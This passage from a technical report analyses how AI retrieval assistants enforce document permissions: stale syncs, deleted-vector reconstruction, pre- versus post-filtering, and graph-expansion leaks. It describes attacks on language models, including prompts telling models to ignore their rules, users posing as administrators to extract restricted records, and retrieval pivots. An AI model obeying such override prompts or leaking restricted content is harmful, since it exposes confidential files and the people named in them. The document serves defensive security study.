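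If revocations take half a day on average to reach the index, a firm that revokes ten permissions a day would have about five outdated ones in its index at any moment, and an organisation that revokes 2,000 a day would have about 1,000. Staff are unlikely to complain about them, since they report documents they can't find much more readily than documents they shouldn't have found.

The harm also depends on how fast someone uses the old access. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a sales agent that performed 100 operations per time step with a credential that stayed valid for 60 steps after it was revoked. The agent carried out 6,000 unauthorized operations. Rechecking the credential after every 50 operations reduced the number to 50, however fast the agent worked. During an average 12-hour lag in updating the index's permissions, a person who asks two questions an hour can ask 24,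 while an agent that runs 100 searches an hour can run 1,200.

Microsoft recommends syncing sensitive material more often and using SharePoint notifications to trigger an update when permissions change. An hourly sync cuts the average lag to 30 minutes but requires 24 times as many permission reads as a daily one. Notifications require fewer reads, but a lost one leaves the old permission in place, so a regular sync is still necessary. Microsoft's customer accepted a known delay. *Beyond Similarity Search* measured a gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a record's metadata and updating its vector in the database, which is negligible compared with the lag from a daily sync.

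Recording a revocation has no effect unless the search checks the record. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested this in AI agents' memory stores, which marked facts as revoked when newer ones replaced them. Prompting the model to disregard outdated facts reduced unsafe actions only from 43.1 to 37.2 percent, because nothing in the context showed which facts were outdated. When a filter at the store removed the marked records, no unsafe actions occurred in 1,620 trials. The tests covered outdated facts, not reading rights, but a revocation mark on a document chunk also has no effect if the search ignores it.

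### Asking the source at query time

The assistant can avoid relying on stale copies by checking permissions in the source system while it answers. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a service that combines the two methods for SharePoint. The service uses the copied lists to narrow the search, then checks each candidate document against the user's current access in SharePoint. Permission changes typically take effect within about two minutes.

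This live check can only remove documents. If the head of personnel gives Mara access to a file this morning, the old copied list will keep it out of the candidates, so it won't be checked against SharePoint's current permissions. Until the next sync, the assistant may therefore show her too little, which is safer than showing her too much.

A firm can also let the source system run the search. Microsoft's Copilot Retrieval API searches the index behind Microsoft 365 Copilot and returns passages the user is allowed to read, so the firm doesn't need a second index. Microsoft limits it to 200 requests per user per hour and 25 results per request. That is plenty for Mara, but an agent that searches 20 times per question would reach the hourly limit after ten questions.

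The table uses invented traffic for Mara's firm: 200 employees ask 20 questions a day, and each search returns candidates from ten documents.

| Method | Age of the permission | Delay added to an answer | Daily load on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied lists, daily sync | Up to 24 hours, plus any cache | Only the lookup of the user's groups | 1,000 permission reads |
| Copied lists, then a live check | About two minutes in the AWS design | One round trip if the checks run in parallel | 1,000 reads and 40,000 checks |
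| Search at the source | As current as the source's own search | A complete remote search | 4,000 searches |

If SharePoint goes down, copied lists keep working while the other two methods stop. A daily or hourly copy is probably good enough for most of the firm's library, with live checks for personnel, legal and merger files.

The firm can also keep permissions in a separate authorization service such as OpenFGA, which stores the fact that a document belongs to a folder and works out inherited access when the application queries it. Removing a group from a folder then means changing one relationship instead of 3,600 chunk records, and the application can check many documents in one request. If the permissions originate in SharePoint, though, the firm still has to sync them into the service, and they can go stale there too.

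### Deleted documents and the vectors they leave behind

When someone deletes a file, its chunks must also leave the index. The SharePoint indexer detects deletions on its next run, according to Microsoft's *Index data from SharePoint document libraries*. Indexers for Azure's general file storage don't track deletions by default. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* warns that a deletion policy must be in place from the first run. If an administrator adds the policy later, files deleted before that stay in the index, and Microsoft suggests building a new one. To delete a file safely, Microsoft says to flag it for deletion, let the indexer remove its entries, and only then erase the file.

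A deleted vector may stay on disk until someone rebuilds the index. Many vector databases arrange vectors in a graph called HNSW, which links each vector to its near neighbours, and search by following the links. Removing a vector would break paths through the graph, so the database marks it as deleted and leaves it out of results, which is called soft deletion.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested what an intruder could do with such leftovers. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia texts into the database ChromaDB, deleted 500 through its normal interface and confirmed that the database no longer returned them. They then read all 500 vectors directly from the index file and ran them through Vec2Text, a model that reconstructs text from vectors. The reconstructions scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 (no overlap)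 to 1 (identical text). In a separate test of 98 biographies of living people, Vec2Text recovered 25.5 percent of the personal names.

Some of that 0.207 is chance overlap. When the researchers added so much noise that a vector no longer resembled the original, Vec2Text still scored about 0.073 by writing generic text. A poor reconstruction can still contain a name, however.

The attack requires access to the raw index files or a backup, so Mara couldn't carry it out by questioning the assistant. If the chunks' text were stored beside the vectors, an intruder could read it directly, without Vec2Text.

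As a defence, Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypt the deleted vectors and destroy the key, a method they call epoch key rotation. It cut the score from 0.207 to 0.000 and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. The key must be erased beyond recovery, which an ordinary deletion in the database SQLite may not do. Neither key rotation nor a rebuild helps against someone who copied the index beforehand. The encrypted vectors also remain in the graph and can make searches less accurate, so the firm needs to remove them periodically.

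The unprotected vectors scored only 0.009 on real intensive-care notes, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a weak attacker, because off-the-shelf Vec2Text handled medical language poorly. After Chakraborttii and colleagues trained it on medical text and changed how it generated its output, the score rose to 0.232 on the notes they had set aside for testing. A defence tested only against the off-the-shelf version would have appeared to work even if it protected nothing.

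### When a label is missing or a lookup fails

Permission checks can fail because a directory is offline, a certificate has expired or a permission field is empty. A system fails closed if it then returns no documents, and fails open if it returns them anyway. An assistant for restricted files has to fail closed, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's default of no access.

Azure AI Search returns an error, with no partial results, if it can't evaluate permissions. But two preview versions from 2025 returned every document when an application used a service key and sent no user token, so a programmer who forgot the token could expose the whole index. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and a query without a user token now returns only public documents.

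An application shouldn't treat a failed group lookup as proof that the user has no groups. If access lists only grant access, this mistake just hides documents. But if one rule opens a file to "All employees" and another denies it to "Contractors", a contractor whose groups fail to load gets access. AWS warns that if the code that builds the filter fails open, it will expose documents from other groups. If an application tries to limit a search in Microsoft's Retrieval API to one client's folder but writes the filter incorrectly, the search runs without that limit. The user's own permissions still apply, but a consultant with access to two competing clients could get both clients' material in one answer.

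Failing closed reduces availability, and the cause can be hard to see. In AWS's SharePoint design, an expired certificate blocks everyone's access to documents, and users see few or no results instead of an error. They may conclude that the document doesn't exist, or press an administrator to loosen the permissions. The assistant should therefore record failed lookups separately from searches that found nothing. Administrators also need a way to inspect the permissions in the index. *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support for debugging* (2026) describes the two calls AWS added for this in September 2026. In Azure, an administrator with special rights can run a search that ignores the permission filter and check that every chunk of the redundancy plan carries its four codes.

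## Placing the permission check before, during or after the search

Even when every chunk in the index is labelled with its permissions, a program has to apply them. Pre-filtering restricts the search to documents Mara may read. Post-filtering searches everything, then removes forbidden chunks before the model receives them. Output filtering lets the model read forbidden chunks, then tries to remove their content from its answer. A database can also enforce the permissions on every read, whatever the application requests. The choice determines which programs handle the text of the redundancy plan and can affect whether Mara gets a useful answer.

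### The four designs in pseudocode

In the code below, `q` is the vector of the question. The test `may_read` is true when the user, or one of the user's groups, is on the chunk's access list. A pre-filtered search passes that test to the search engine as a condition:

```
found  = index.search(q, k = 10, where = may_read(user, chunk))
answer = model(question, found)
```

The search engine holds all 1,000 documents and may compare `q` with vectors from documents Mara may not read, but it returns only chunks she may read. The application and the model never receive the plan. The weak point is the `where` condition, which the application has to supply with every search. If a programmer writes a second search function and leaves the condition out, the engine can return chunks from any document.

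Databases such as PostgreSQL offer row-level security to prevent this mistake. An administrator attaches the rule to the table once, and the database then applies it to every query:

```
# once, by the administrator
on every read of table chunks:
    show a row only if may_read(current_user, row)

# for every question
db.begin(current_user = user)     # taken from the login
found  = db.search(q, k = 10)
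db.end()                          # clears current_user
answer = model(question, found)
```

Here the application and the model receive only permitted chunks, even if the application's code requests all of them. But applications usually reuse database connections to save time, and if the code fails to clear Mara's name from `current_user`, the next person's question may run with her permissions. PostgreSQL also exempts superusers and, by default, the table's owner from row rules, so the assistant must not connect as either.

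A post-filter runs in the application:

```
found   = index.search(q, k = 10)
allowed = [c for c in found if may_read(user, c)]
answer  = model(question, allowed)
```

When the permission check runs after the search, the search engine returns the redundancy plan, and the application holds its text briefly before dropping it. The model receives only the remaining results. If a reranker scores the results before the check, it also receives the plan's text, and an outside company may operate that reranker.

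Output filtering moves the check to the end:

```
found  = index.search(q, k = 10)
draft  = model(question, found)
answer = remove_forbidden(draft, user)
```

Now the search engine, the application and the model all handle the plan before any permission check. If another company runs the model, the plan has also left the firm's systems by then.

### How many readable results survive

A post-filter can protect the plan perfectly and still leave Mara without an answer. She may read 50 of 1,000 documents, or 5 percent. If each search result independently has a 5 percent chance of being readable, ten results contain 0.5 readable ones on average, and the chance that they contain none is

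0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The filter would therefore leave the model with no documents for about three questions in five, even if a helpful document that Mara may read ranked thirtieth. The application can compensate by fetching more candidates. It needs 59 for a 95 percent chance of at least one readable result, because 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. Filling all ten places takes 200 candidates on average, and fetching about 310 gives a 95 percent chance of filling them.

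| Share of documents the user may read | Readable among ten results, on average | Chance of none | Results needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 299 |
| 5% (Mara) | 0.5 | 60% | 59 |
| 20% | 2 | 11% | 14 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 5 |

The independence assumption fails in real collections because restricted files cluster by subject. Suppose half of Mara's questions concern subjects on which she may read 10 percent of the closest chunks, and the other half concern subjects on which she may read none. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance of an empty result rises to 67 percent, which is (0.9¹⁰ + 1) / 2. For the second half of her questions, retrieving more candidates only adds documents about other subjects.

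Clustering can also help her, because people mostly ask about their own work and can usually open the files on it. The table is therefore a rough guide, and a firm should measure how often its own filter returns nothing, using real questions and real permissions. It should measure this separately for staff with narrow access, since an average over all staff would hide how often they get no results.

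Arceo and Narsing measured how much relevant material is lost by filtering after the search in sqlite-vec, a small vector store that can't apply a permission condition during the search. They fetched five times as many candidates as they needed, then removed those the user wasn't permitted to see. Recall@5, the share of relevant material that appears in the top five results, fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks in the store to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. The filter kept leakage at zero throughout and added at most 3 milliseconds.

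Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the permission condition during the search, and they report that this removes the trade-off. In practice, whether it does depends on how the engine applies the condition. Many engines search by following the links of an HNSW graph, and 19 out of 20 vectors in that graph are forbidden to Mara. If the engine refuses to step through forbidden vectors, it loses paths that lead to permitted ones. If it steps through them and keeps only permitted ones, it may stop before it has found ten permitted vectors. An engine that examines 40 vectors and then applies the condition will find about two that she may read.

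A row rule can run into the same problem, because some databases apply it only to the rows the graph search has already returned. No forbidden row leaves the database, but Mara may get fewer than ten results. For someone with access as narrow as hers, the simplest fix is to skip the graph search and compare `q` with every chunk she may read. At 12 chunks per document, that is 600 comparisons, which take almost no time.

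### What "exposed" means in the dispute over post-filtering

Some researchers consider post-filtering wrong in principle, however many results survive. Namboothiri proposes Authorization-First Retrieval, which treats authorization as a precondition for defining the set of candidates. Windley takes a similar position in *Authorization Before Retrieval*. Write *C*(*q*, *u*) for the candidate set, with *K*(*q*, *u*) for the context and *R*(*u*) for the chunks the user may read, as before. Authorization-First Retrieval requires

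*C*(*q*, *u*) ⊆ *R*(*u*)

whereas a correct assistant needs only *K*(*q*, *u*) ⊆ *R*(*u*). If the context comes entirely from the candidates, meeting Namboothiri's requirement also guarantees a clean context. But a post-filter guarantees one as well, because it sets *K* = *C* ∩ *R*, and that set lies within *R* whatever the search returned.

Liu and colleagues' survey of protection methods reports that retrieving first and checking permissions afterwards "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries". The figure comes from Namboothiri's 2026 paper *Authorization-First Retrieval*. The survey's appendix calls it a "structural leak rate" and specifies that it counts unauthorized chunks retrieved, so "exposes" means that the search fetched them. The figure includes chunks that the application discards before they reach the model or the user, so it does not measure how often the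 model read forbidden text.

A rate defined this way is high for almost anyone with limited access. If each search draws ten results independently, a user barred from only 18 percent of the documents would have at least one forbidden candidate in about 86 percent of searches (1 − 0.82¹⁰). For Mara, who is barred from 95 percent, the rate would be almost 100 percent, even if the post-filter blocked all forbidden text.

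The same appendix entry reports leaks in answers at rates of 41.3 and 29.5 percent, falling to zero under Authorization-First Retrieval. The study detected these leaks by matching keywords. A working post-filter would have prevented such leaks by keeping the text from the model. Either forbidden chunks reached the model in the systems Namboothiri used for comparison, or the keywords appeared in answers for reasons other than a leak. The figures are evidence against missing or faulty filters, but they provide little evidence about a filter that removes every forbidden chunk before it reaches the model.

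The main evidence for post-filtering comes from a different kind of system, the long-term memory of a personal agent that talks with its owner and other people, one-on-one and in groups (Sibo Liu, 2026, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*). Each remembered fact has an audience, normally the people who were present when the agent learned it. The fact may enter the context only if everyone now in the conversation belongs to that audience.

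Liu generated 10,000 artificial conversation histories and compared several ways of choosing what enters the context. The post-filtering design selected the 20 top-ranked items without checking permissions, removed the forbidden ones and built the context from the rest. This design and two other comparison designs that enforced permissions produced 180,000 contexts in total, and none contained a forbidden item. Retrieval with no permission check put forbidden items into 82 percent of its 100,000 contexts.

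Namboothiri counted what the search fetched and Sibo Liu counted what was about to reach the model, so their results don't conflict. For the same questions, a single post-filter could score 86.1 percent on Namboothiri's measure and zero on Liu's.

Sibo Liu also found that the post-filter retrieved permitted facts as well as designs that checked permission before ranking (Recall@5 of 0.972 in each case). This result doesn't apply to Mara, because at most eight distracting facts about other people competed for the 20 places in Sibo Liu's histories, which always left enough places for permitted facts. Mara's 20 candidates would contain one readable result on average, and none 36 percent of the time. Her situation is closer to Arceo and Narsing's test, in which recall collapsed.

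Retrieval without a check did worse than either, with a recall of 0.674, because facts meant for other people displaced permitted facts from the results. A permission check can therefore improve an assistant's answers as well as protect the documents.

OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* allows the permission check before or after the search. To pre-filter, the application gets a list of the documents the user may read from the service and passes it to the search. To post-filter, the application searches first and then checks each candidate with the service. Both methods keep unauthorized documents from the model. For custom pipelines, OpenFGA recommends placing the check between retrieval and generation. Mara's pre-filtering list has only 50 documents, but a user who can read 100,000 files would need a list too long for many search engines to handle well.

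The main disagreement is about how far to trust the programs that run between the search and the filter. The application might cache candidates or write them to a debugging log, and several times as many people may be able to read that log as can read the plan itself. A reranker or another agent might also process the candidates before they are filtered. The number of results left after filtering can reveal something too. Sibo Liu summarizes Namboothiri as arguing that authorization must come before any learned component, which includes a reranker. A post-filter should therefore run immediately after the search, and the application shouldn't log the text of anything the filter drops. With those precautions, a better reason for Mara's firm to prefer pre-filtering is that post-filtering can leave too few results the user is allowed to read.

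### Enforcing the rule in the database

Pre-filtering in application code still works only if programmers remember to include the condition in every query. Liu and colleagues report that Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) tested row-level security as a replacement and found that leakage between tenants fell from 0.2 percent to zero across 1,000 queries. That difference of two queries is too small to show that row-level security is better, since the true leakage rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The stronger argument is that the database applies the rule to every ordinary query, including those that programmers add later.

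Liu and colleagues cite Arceo and Narsing beside this result as evidence for moving the check into the database engine. But Arceo and Narsing stored their vectors in sqlite-vec, which can't filter during a search. They got their result of zero by checking permissions on the whole store before the search and on individual chunks after it. This is better evidence for thorough permission checks, including post-filtering, than for database enforcement.

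The experiments also show why the permission check has to run on a server that the firm controls. A version that left the check to the user's own software leaked nothing in the tests, but a user who tampered with that software could call an unchecked search, and the leaks would return. Ninety further probes tried to retrieve forbidden documents using instructions such as a demand to ignore earlier rules. With the check in place, none succeeded, because the store never returned the documents, regardless of the prompt. Without the check, 62 to 80 percent of the probes retrieved another tenant's data.

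The rule must also cover every way of reading the data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a commercial memory service that was supposed to keep separate records for each group of agents. When a program requested a record by its identifier, the service checked that the request came from the right customer but didn't check the group, and it returned all 164 records that should have been out of reach. Its search function applied a group filter only partly, and about 44 percent of probes from other groups still found the record. A row rule in the underlying database would have covered both searches and direct requests, provided the database knew which group each request came from.

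Row rules suit firms whose permissions are already in the database in a simple form. If access depends on nested groups, folder inheritance and a directory run by another company, the rule becomes slow or has to rely on copied lists, which lag behind permission changes. The firm must also keep its vectors in a database that supports such rules, which may mean moving them.

### Filters that infer permission from content

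Many firms have files with no reliable access lists at all, and a language model can guess from the text who ought to see them. ARBITER, a filter by Lorenzo and colleagues (2025), uses AI to enforce access by role. According to Liu and colleagues, it made the right decision 85 percent of the time on 389 queries, which leaves about 58 wrong decisions. Its F1 score was 0.89. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of flagged cases that were correct) and recall *R* (the share of true cases that the filter flagged):

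F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

ARBITER scored far higher than no filter at all (0.32 to 0.43), but slightly lower than a simple filter with fixed rules (0.93 to 0.94), the ordinary method it might replace. F1 also doesn't separate errors that show someone a forbidden document from errors that only withhold a permitted one, and a firm would want to know how many of the 58 errors were of each kind.

Byun and colleagues (2025) tested a filter with a different purpose, which is to stop employees from sending confidential questions to language models outside the company. It caught 99.01 percent of them in the main test, but only 74.35 percent when the questions were ambiguous and left out project names. The result illustrates a weakness of judging confidentiality by wording, although it doesn't measure access to documents. An employee can easily ask about a merger without using its code name, just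 as Mara reached the redundancy plan by asking about her budget. An access list avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on how a question is worded.

Learned components can still help if an ordinary permission check limits what they can return. In a 2026 study by Mouzouni, listed by Liu and colleagues, a system had to send each of 200 questions to the right collection. It chose correctly only 63 to 75 percent of the time but never returned an unauthorized result. The mistakes reduced only accuracy, as they should in a well-designed assistant. A firm can similarly use a model to suggest permissions for unlabelled files if it keeps the files closed to everyone until an owner confirms the suggestion.

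### Redacting a document before the model reads it

A filter that accepts or rejects whole chunks can't separate open from restricted text within a chunk, such as one from the budget memo that includes a paragraph about job cuts. SD-RAG, a system by Masoud and colleagues (2026), removes the restricted text in a separate step after retrieval and passes the rest to the model that writes the answer. If Mara isn't allowed to read the paragraph about job cuts, she can't get that model to reveal it by slipping an instruction into her question, because the model never receives the paragraph.

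Liu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 58 percent in SD-RAG's privacy score. This is a relative change in a score, so it doesn't show that the system removed 58 percent of leaks or that the remaining leaks were harmless. The protection depends on the redaction step. If code deletes labelled fields or paragraphs, redaction is only as reliable as the labels. If a language model decides what to delete, it will sometimes miss a sentence.

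Redaction can also remove too much. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Zhu and colleagues that replaced sensitive names and details. Privacy leakage fell from 0.23 to 0.17 on medical conversations and from 0.63 to 0.33 on questions about Enron's emails, but anonymizing could reduce retrieval recall by up to 35 percent. Moving the restricted paragraph to its own file is still better for a few important memos, while redaction makes more sense for thousands of mixed documents that nobody has time to split.

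Business databases make the same task easier because the restricted part is often a single field, such as salary. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three questions: whether the user may ask about this person or customer, whether the user may use this source, and which fields the system must mask. It recommends checking permissions outside the language model and before the query runs. If Mara asks for her team's budget and everyone's salary, the system can refuse the whole request, answer the budget part and explain what it left out, or ask her to narrow the question. Leaving out the salaries without telling her would be the worst choice, because she might think the answer is complete.

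### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an access check

The easiest protection to add is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model what the user may know. This only makes the model less likely to mention restricted text, and the likelihood still depends partly on how the user phrases the question. An access check gives the same result for the same user and document whatever the phrasing.

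*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such instructions help. Two models received records from a medical management system and questions from users at different permission levels. With no permission rules, the models revealed restricted information in about 97 percent of cases. With the rules in the prompt, the rate fell to 9.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. When users pretended to be administrators or told the model to ignore its rules, Llama's rate rose to 14.0 percent. The rules also made Qwen's permitted answers considerably worse.

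Even 9 percent is too high for a document like the redundancy plan. If 20 questions bring the plan into the context and each has an independent 9 percent chance of revealing something, the chance of at least one leak is 85 percent (1 − 0.91²⁰). Both models are small and date from 2024, and stronger ones may follow the rules more reliably. But a firm would have to test each new model, and even a good result would only show that leaks are rare. A permission check before the model keeps the plan's text out of the context, so the model can't reveal it.

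Instructing the model not to disclose restricted facts can also fail to help. Liu and colleagues told four models not to disclose facts found only in the document collection, then let an attacker ask up to seven questions. With the instruction, the share of hidden facts the attacker recovered went from 42.5 to 43.8 percent on Qwen3-8B. It fell clearly only on Mistral-7B, from 30.4 to 23.8 percent.

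Asking the model to apply the firm's full access policy makes the task even harder. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, found that a separate step for verifying permission reduced wrongful approvals. But every system they tested became less reliable as policies grew longer and more complex, and real company policies tend to be both. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which covers the related case of agents that decide for themselves what they may read, concludes that business systems still have to enforce authorization, because an agent's judgement can't stop it if it fetches data before checking.

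Sun and colleagues propose adjusting the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, according to the user's permission level. Leakage fell to zero on Llama and to 2.5 percent on Qwen. Under attack, leakage on Llama was 1.0 percent. The researchers describe the method as a way to strengthen existing access control, not replace it, and offer no formal guarantee. It requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents its model usually doesn't have.

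### What an output filter can still catch

An output filter can examine the actual answer, but it has to recognize forbidden content in any wording. Liu and colleagues tested a filter against copied phrases on Qwen3-8B. The attacker had recovered 3.3 percent of the hidden facts after one question, 5.0 percent after two and 48.3 percent after three. Without the filter, the attacker recovered 60.0 percent in three questions, so the protection was modest, although a tester who asked each question only once would have judged it nearly perfect. In a related test of four models, the filter also intervened in 7 to 17 percent of answers to ordinary questions, though the average quality of those answers barely changed.

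*Revoked but Still Authoritative*, the study of outdated facts in agents' memory, also found that an output check did worse than a filter placed before the model. With one memory store, the output check reduced unsafe actions from 42.1 to 17.2 percent, while the filter reduced them to zero.

An output filter is still useful for text that has a recognizable form and should never appear in any answer, such as passwords or account numbers. It can also raise an alarm when an earlier check has failed. The redundancy plan has no recognizable form, so a filter that deleted every mention of job cuts would also remove the public announcement, and one that looked only for exact passages would miss a paraphrase such as "your team will be three people smaller".

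### Combining a broad filter with an exact check

Many assistants can filter both before and after the search. In a talk at a finance-industry conference, Corkrean (2026) recommended a coarse filter that takes little computation before the search, for example by organisation, and then an exact permission check on the remaining candidates. The application can send many of these checks to the authorization service in one request and stop once it has enough results. *RAG with Access Control* (Maheshwar, 2026) shows how to apply permissions both before and after retrieval with SpiceDB, an authorization database from Maheshwar's employer, AuthZed.

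The coarse filter reduces the shortage of results. Suppose it limits Mara's search to 100 documents relevant to her department, including all 50 that she may read. Half of the candidates are now readable instead of one in 20, and the chance that none of ten results is readable drops from 60 to 0.1 percent (still assuming independent draws). The exact check can then query the source system about 10 or 20 documents, whereas checking all 1,000 would take too long.

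A coarse filter must not exclude documents that the user is allowed to read. If the legal department shares one contract with Mara by name, a department filter will hide it, and the exact check can't restore it. The filter therefore needs an exception for documents shared with individuals, or the firm has to accept that some shared files won't appear.

Checks that rely on the same data can also fail together. In Liu and colleagues' tests, wrong permission labels caused the filter to let through 12.5 percent of the documents it should have blocked. Checking the same labels both before and after the search would have let through the same documents. A second check adds the most protection when it uses a different record, such as the source's current permissions instead of the index's copy.

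Permission checks are rarely slow enough to justify skipping them. In Arceo and Narsing's system, the permission steps added about 19 milliseconds to a search, including roughly 14 to confirm the user's identity with a server. A rented model then took three to seven seconds to write the answer.

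## Checking permission again at every later retrieval step

A permission filter can keep the redundancy plan out of Mara's first search and still not keep it out of the context, because many assistants fetch more text after that search. They follow connections from the results, open the full document behind a passage, or reuse text from an earlier question. If the first search returns *C* and the later steps add the sets *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on, the context is

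*K* = *C* ∪ *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ ∪ …

The context stays within *R*(*u*), the chunks Mara may read, only if each of these sets does. Filtering *C* does not affect the others.

### How a graph leads from a permitted chunk to a forbidden one

Some assistants combine vector search with a knowledge graph, a network of entities (such as people, places, projects and suppliers) and the connections between them. The graph helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents. To build it, software scans every chunk for names and links the chunk to each entity it mentions. When Mara asks about her team's budget, the assistant then works as follows:

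1. The vector search, which covers only documents she may read, returns a chunk of the budget guidelines.
2. The assistant looks for entities in that chunk and finds the Leeds office, where Mara's team works.
3. It follows the graph from the Leeds office to other chunks that mention the office, including one from the redundancy plan.
4. It adds those chunks to the context.

The path runs from a permitted chunk to a shared entity to a forbidden chunk. The Leeds office is not secret, and both documents have correct access lists. The leak happens because step 3 runs after the permission check and does not check permission again.

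Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, calls this a retrieval pivot and measures it in two ways. Retrieval Pivot Risk is the share of queries whose context holds any unauthorized item:

RPR(*u*) = (queries with at least one unauthorized item in the context) / (all queries)

It applies the idea of Nouyep and colleagues' query violation rate to the final context. Leakage@k is the number of unauthorized items in one query's context, so it also shows how much unauthorized text got through.

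### What Thornton measured

The main test used 1,000 synthetic documents belonging to four tenants: engineering, finance, personnel and security. Each document had one of four sensitivity levels, from public to restricted. The test user was an engineer with "internal" clearance, the second-lowest level, so any document from another tenant was forbidden, as was any confidential or restricted one. Thornton asked 350 ordinary questions, such as ones about a named system's architecture, and 150 designed to provoke leaks.

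Vector search with a tenant filter leaked nothing. With graph expansion added, 334 of the 350 ordinary questions brought at least one forbidden item into the context, without anyone having to plant documents. The context contained an average of 16 forbidden items out of about 110.

Thornton repeated the test on emails from the energy company Enron and on annual reports filed with the US securities regulator.

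| Collection | Tenants | Queries that leaked | Forbidden items per query | Items in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic documents | 4 business units | 334 of 350 (RPR 0.954) | 16.0 | 110 |
| 50,000 Enron emails | 5 departments | 139 of 200 (RPR 0.695) | 7.1 | 45 |
| 887 sections of company filings | 4 industries | 17 of 200 (RPR 0.085) | 0.4 | 39 |

Vector search with the tenant filter scored zero on the emails and filings too. (The paper describes the 200 Enron questions as half ordinary in one place and all ordinary in another, so the 0.695 may not be purely a figure for everyday use.)

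Thornton attributes the differences to the number of entities that tenants share, which was 40 in the synthetic documents, 19 at Enron and 13 in the filings. This is plausible, but it rests on only three collections, and another of Thornton's tests complicates it. Increasing the number of deliberately shared entities in the synthetic collection from zero to 40 raised the average number of leaked items from 21.5 to 34.5 but left RPR between 0.93 and 0.95. More than half of the ordinary questions that leaked (175 of 334) didn't pass through any recognized shared entity. Dates, sums of money and generic terms also connected the tenants' documents. In Mara's firm, the guidelines and the plan might both mention 1 April, and removing the Leeds office from the graph would not break that connection.

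A better embedding model made the leak worse, raising RPR on ordinary questions from 0.954 to 0.994. Its first results were more relevant and named more entities for the expansion to start from.

### Checking every node the expansion returns

Thornton's remedy repeats the permission check for each node *v* (a chunk or an entity) that the expansion reaches:

allowed(*u*, *v*) = (tenant of *v* = tenant of *u*) ∧ (sensitivity of *v* ≤ clearance of *u*)

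This check brought leakage to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. Median search time was essentially unchanged, at 26.7 milliseconds without the check and 26.5 with it.

Any program that applies the check correctly must score zero, because the check removes exactly the chunks that Thornton's measures count as leaks. The tests do show that the check is fast and leaves a useful amount of text. The context still held 56 items on average, compared with ten from vector search alone.

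The check is a post-filter that runs after the expansion has finished and before the model receives anything. The graph software still reaches the redundancy plan, but the check then drops it. Thornton suggests that stopping the expansion at unauthorized nodes would be more efficient and equally safe. However, a firm would need to relabel the entities before making that change. Shared entities such as the Leeds office have an empty tenant label, so they always fail the check, and an expansion that stopped at them would also miss permitted chunks beyond them.

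Even in the version Thornton tested, the check discards every shared entity. The check reduced the average number of permitted items in the context from 94 to 56. Thornton attributes the whole loss to the discarded entities and notes that answers to questions such as who works on a certain project may get worse.

The check blocks the leak because the forbidden chunks fail on their own labels. In places, the paper instead credits the removal of entities, but the expansion has already passed through them by the time the check runs. It should therefore be possible to keep the entities. Thornton outlines a way to do this but did not test it. The system would label each entity with all the tenants whose documents mention it, let the expansion pass through an entity if the user's tenant is among them, and still check each chunk at the end.

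That design can still leak restricted information through the relations between entities. When an entity enters the context, the model receives its name, its type and up to three of its relations to other entities. Mara is allowed to know that the Leeds office exists, but a relation such as "Leeds office: loses three posts" could come from the redundancy plan. Thornton's measures don't count entities as leaks, so they would miss this. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) treats entities and relationships as content that an attacker can steal, and reports that the share leaked grew as the number of queries rose from 50 to 250. Each relation therefore needs a record of its source document and that document's permissions.

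Limiting the size of the expansion also reduced leaks. With no permission check, the RPR on questions designed to provoke leaks was about 0.93 with a limit of 100 nodes, about 0.66 with 50, and zero with 25. The smallest limit worked because the expansion ended before it reached another tenant's chunks. In a graph with different connections, the 25 nearest nodes might include the redundancy plan.

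Limiting the depth of expansion has a similar weakness. Expanding by one step leaked nothing in Thornton's tests because they counted from the permitted chunk, which put the forbidden chunk two steps away. Software that counts from the Leeds office instead would reach the plan in one step.

### Do a few wrong labels break the check?

Liu and colleagues reported in their survey, citing Thornton, that graph-retrieval defences "remain vulnerable" when 5 to 10 percent of document labels are randomly corrupted. Thornton's appendices don't support this. In one test, Thornton randomly changed the sensitivity labels of up to 5 percent of the nodes. In another, planted documents carried forged tenant labels, at rates of up to 10 percent. The check let nothing through in either test. The survey's own results table also records only the fall in RPR from 0.95 to zero.

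The survey's warning may still be right, because Thornton did not test the most dangerous error, in which a confidential document wrongly carries the user's own tenant label. Changing a sensitivity label, as one test did, leaves the tenant label intact, so the check still rejects another tenant's document. Forging labels on planted documents, as the other did, doesn't change the labels on anyone's confidential files.

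A rough calculation suggests that this would matter. Suppose an expansion reaches 16 chunks that belong to the other three tenants and are within the user's clearance. If 5 percent of chunks have a wrong tenant label, spread evenly over the three wrong choices, each of the 16 has a chance of about 1.7 percent of carrying the user's label. The chance that at least one gets through is then

1 − (1 − 0.05/3)¹⁶ ≈ 0.24

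With 10 percent of labels wrong, it is 42 percent. A check that shows no leaks when labels are correct could leak on a quarter of such questions if the library is carelessly labelled.

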